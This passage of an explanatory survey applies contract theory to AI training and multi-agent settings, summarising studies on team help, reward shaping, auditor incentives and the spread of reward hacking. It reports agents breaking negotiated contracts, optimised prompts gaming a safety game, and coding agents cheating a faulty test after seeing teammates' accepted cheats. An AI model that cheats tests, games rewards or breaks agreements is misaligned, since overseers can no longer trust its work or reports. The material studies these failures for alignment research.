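The teacher in the main model checks accuracy for free. Sreenivas and Larson show that a fixed cost of checking would not change the best share, but a high enough cost would make the contract not worth offering. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), the teacher gets a first signal about the work and then decides whether to pay for a closer inspection.

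### Helping a teammate at a loss

In a team, one agent's effort may mainly benefit another. Malenfant (2026) built a game around this in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Each of two agents must choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe, and only its teammate can find out which. To find out, the teammate must pay a query fee and give up the chance to earn 0.35 on its own task. It can then post a warning.

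To isolate the incentive, Malenfant scripted the teammate so that a query always led to team success and skipping it always led to failure. Success was worth 1 in total, of which the agent received a share s. With a query fee of k, helping pays only if

s > 0.35 + k

If the fee is 0.10 and the agent's share is 40%, the agent loses 0.05 by helping, while the other 0.60 goes to its teammate. Malenfant put 3,015 decisions of this kind to each of five models, with nine different fees. Three of the models followed the formula closely near the threshold:

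| Model | Helps when it would lose 0.05 | Helps when it would break even | Helps when it would gain 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |

The other two, Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5, helped more than half the time at every share and fee. Fable helped in 98% of the decisions where helping would leave it worse off. Opus helped in 46% of such decisions, so it must have helped more often when the loss was large than when it was only 0.05. Both answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so neither was confused about them. In their explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the teammate away from the unsafe option.

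The fee in this game is only a number in a prompt, like the offers of money that had no effect. It matters here because the prompt makes it part of the score the agent's choice will earn. A model that follows that score more closely will help less when its share is low, even though this hurts the team.

In the full game, both agents had to query, warn each other and act on the warnings. Each would score 0.55 if they did this and 0.35 if they worked alone. Malenfant tested 18 models. Sol succeeded every time and Opus 78% of the time, while the best of the 14 open models succeeded 27% of the time. Fable had been generous in the simplified version, but in the full game it never succeeded and queried in only 27% of cases.

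A contract could give the helper a larger share, but only if both agents kept to it. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents negotiated contracts in ordinary language and then broke them when it was convenient. Forbidding breaches outright and adding incentives based on repeated dealings both made breaches rarer, but often left the agents with substantially less value.

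### The reward model as a contract

In training, rewards do change the model. Developers often train a base model to earn high scores from a reward model, a separate network that scores answers according to people's preferences. They also penalise the base model for drifting from its original behaviour. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a principal-agent game in which the provider of the reward model is the principal, the language model is the agent, and the reward model is the contract.

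The penalty for drifting acts as the student's resistance. If the reward for an answer is r and the strength of the penalty is β, the student's best response is to give each answer with a probability proportional to

(its probability under the base model) × e^(r/β)

Suppose the base model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the first at 1 and the second at 2, and β is 1. If the provider uses those values as the rewards, the probability of the neutral answer rises only to 23%. With rewards of 0 and 3, it rises to 69%, and the average value to the user increases from 1.23 to 1.69. Rewards that match the user's preferences are therefore a poor contract, because they do too little to overcome the base model's bias.

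Rewards overcome this resistance gradually, whereas in economics an agent switches completely once the payment exceeds its cost of effort. In the example, the neutral answer becomes 50% likely when the gap between the two rewards is 2.2, and 90% likely when the gap is 4.4. Doubling β doubles both gaps.

Wang and colleagues prove that the best contract gives the maximum reward to every answer the user values above a threshold and nothing to the rest. The threshold equals the average value that the model delivers under that contract. In practice, they estimate the threshold from sample answers by the base model and replace the sharp step with a smooth curve, so that a tiny difference in quality does not move the reward from nothing to the maximum.

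Wang and colleagues tested this without training the language models, using the reward to steer each model's choice of words as it wrote. The new rewards gave the highest average score in all four setups. In one setup, the average was 2.76 for the base model, 3.23 with a standard steering method and 3.33 when the same method used the new rewards. GPT-4 judged the resulting answers at least as good as those of the standard methods in about 67% of comparisons, but that figure includes ties, so the improvement may be modest. They leave tests in training to future work.

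The principal in this game gives up nothing by granting rewards, because its objective does not subtract them. It caps the reward because very strong rewards can lead a model to produce poor or incoherent text that still scores well. Wang and colleagues compare their limits on the reward, zero and a fixed maximum, to limited liability, but the comparison is loose. Adding 5 to every reward leaves the probabilities in the formula unchanged. Only the distance between the highest and lowest reward matters, so a ban on negative rewards would not restrict the principal at all, whereas it matters to an employee whether they receive a bonus or a fine.

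### Rewarding the checker

A contract can only reward what somebody checks, and a checker that learns needs a reward too. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, train a solver, which answers questions, together with an auditor, which decides whether to check the answers. In their theory, the solver gains an amount Ω from giving a bad answer, and if the auditor catches it, the solver loses an amount D. The auditor gains reward for each catch and loses some for each check and each false alarm. Neither has a reason to change its behaviour when

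share of answers checked = Ω / D

share of good answers = (gain from a catch − cost of a check) / (gain from a catch + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose Ω is 1, the solver's penalty D is 4, and the auditor gains 5 from a catch, loses 1 for a check and loses 3 for a false alarm. The auditor checks 25% of answers, and half the answers are good. Doubling D to 8 halves the checking to 12.5% but leaves the share of good answers at half. To improve the answers, the teacher has to change what it gives the auditor. Raising the gain from a catch to 13 would make 75% of the answers good.

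Agarwal and colleagues do not expect learners to settle at this balance, so they adjust the rewards during training. After each block of training, a controller measures the results and picks one of eight sets of rewards for the next block. In their experiment with small coding models, the solver could write a program or abstain, and the auditor could write a test to expose a bug or stay silent. Wrong programs fell from 62% of all responses to 29% with the controller, but ended at about 60% with either of two fixed sets of rewards.

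On a separate set of problems, the adaptive rewards again led to fewer wrong programs than simple fixed rewards (57% against 84%). But the solver also solved fewer problems, because it abstained much more often. Each method had only one training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

### A student that cannot walk away

Economists usually assume that an agent can reject a contract, so the principal must offer at least what the agent could get elsewhere. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this to language models by treating a prompt as a contract that the model implicitly accepts or rejects. But training also shapes which requests a model rejects, and the trainers can decide how much reward it gets for not answering. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver on its own with a positive reward for abstaining, it came to abstain almost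 every time.

A model cannot leave during training either, and it has no savings to lose. The trainer therefore never has to offer enough to keep it, and can use penalties as freely as bonuses. This removes much of what makes contracts expensive in economics, including the extra 0.1 that the hard-working agent received because of limited liability in Ivanov and colleagues' example.

The student can still satisfy the contract without doing the work. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares a reward function to an incomplete contract, one that cannot cover every situation, and concludes that developers cannot be sure what a trained model is optimising.

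In Malenfant's game, an automatic method rewrote the prompts for Muse to raise its score, without changing the model's parameters. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the use of queries fell from 51% to 0.3%. The unsafe option in the original game always looked best, so the new prompts told the agents to take the second-best-looking option. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke this pattern, and to zero when the worst-looking option became the unsafe one.

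Malenfant then changed the method to reward a query only if it improved the result no matter where the unsafe option was hidden. With prompts written under this rule, Muse queried every time and succeeded in all three versions of the game.

### When a teammate's cheat is accepted

Agents can also learn what a judge will accept by looking at each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. In most experiments, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' code, with each submission labeled as accepted or rejected. The table combines results from several experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

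| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. When an automatic check, rather than a reviewer, supplied the label, most agents copied a cheat even if the check had rejected it.

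Nobody paid these agents, and their parameters did not change. They seem to have used the label as information about what the judge allows, much as the action-signalling dog used praise. Telling agents in one sentence that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests had a similar effect. Of 68 agents that worked alone and saw this sentence, 30 cheated with no cheat to copy, compared with 4 of 68 agents that worked in teams with an empty record and did not see the sentence.

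Information about permission does not explain why rejected cheats spread. Vaid suggests that the record also supplies a method, since it shows code that passes a test no correct program can pass. That code stays visible after the cheat is rejected. The note about the audit is also a weaker deterrent than the fines in the sanctioning games, because a fine lowers the score of the agent that receives it, while the reader of the note only learns that another agent lost something.

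Warnings from honest teammates worked better, provided they came early. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. In another experiment, after a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled, but 82% cheated if the record had already marked it as accepted. Vaid recommends running hidden tests before labelling any work as accepted.

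Most of the effect stayed within a conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test in every one. Its training may explain this, but Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.
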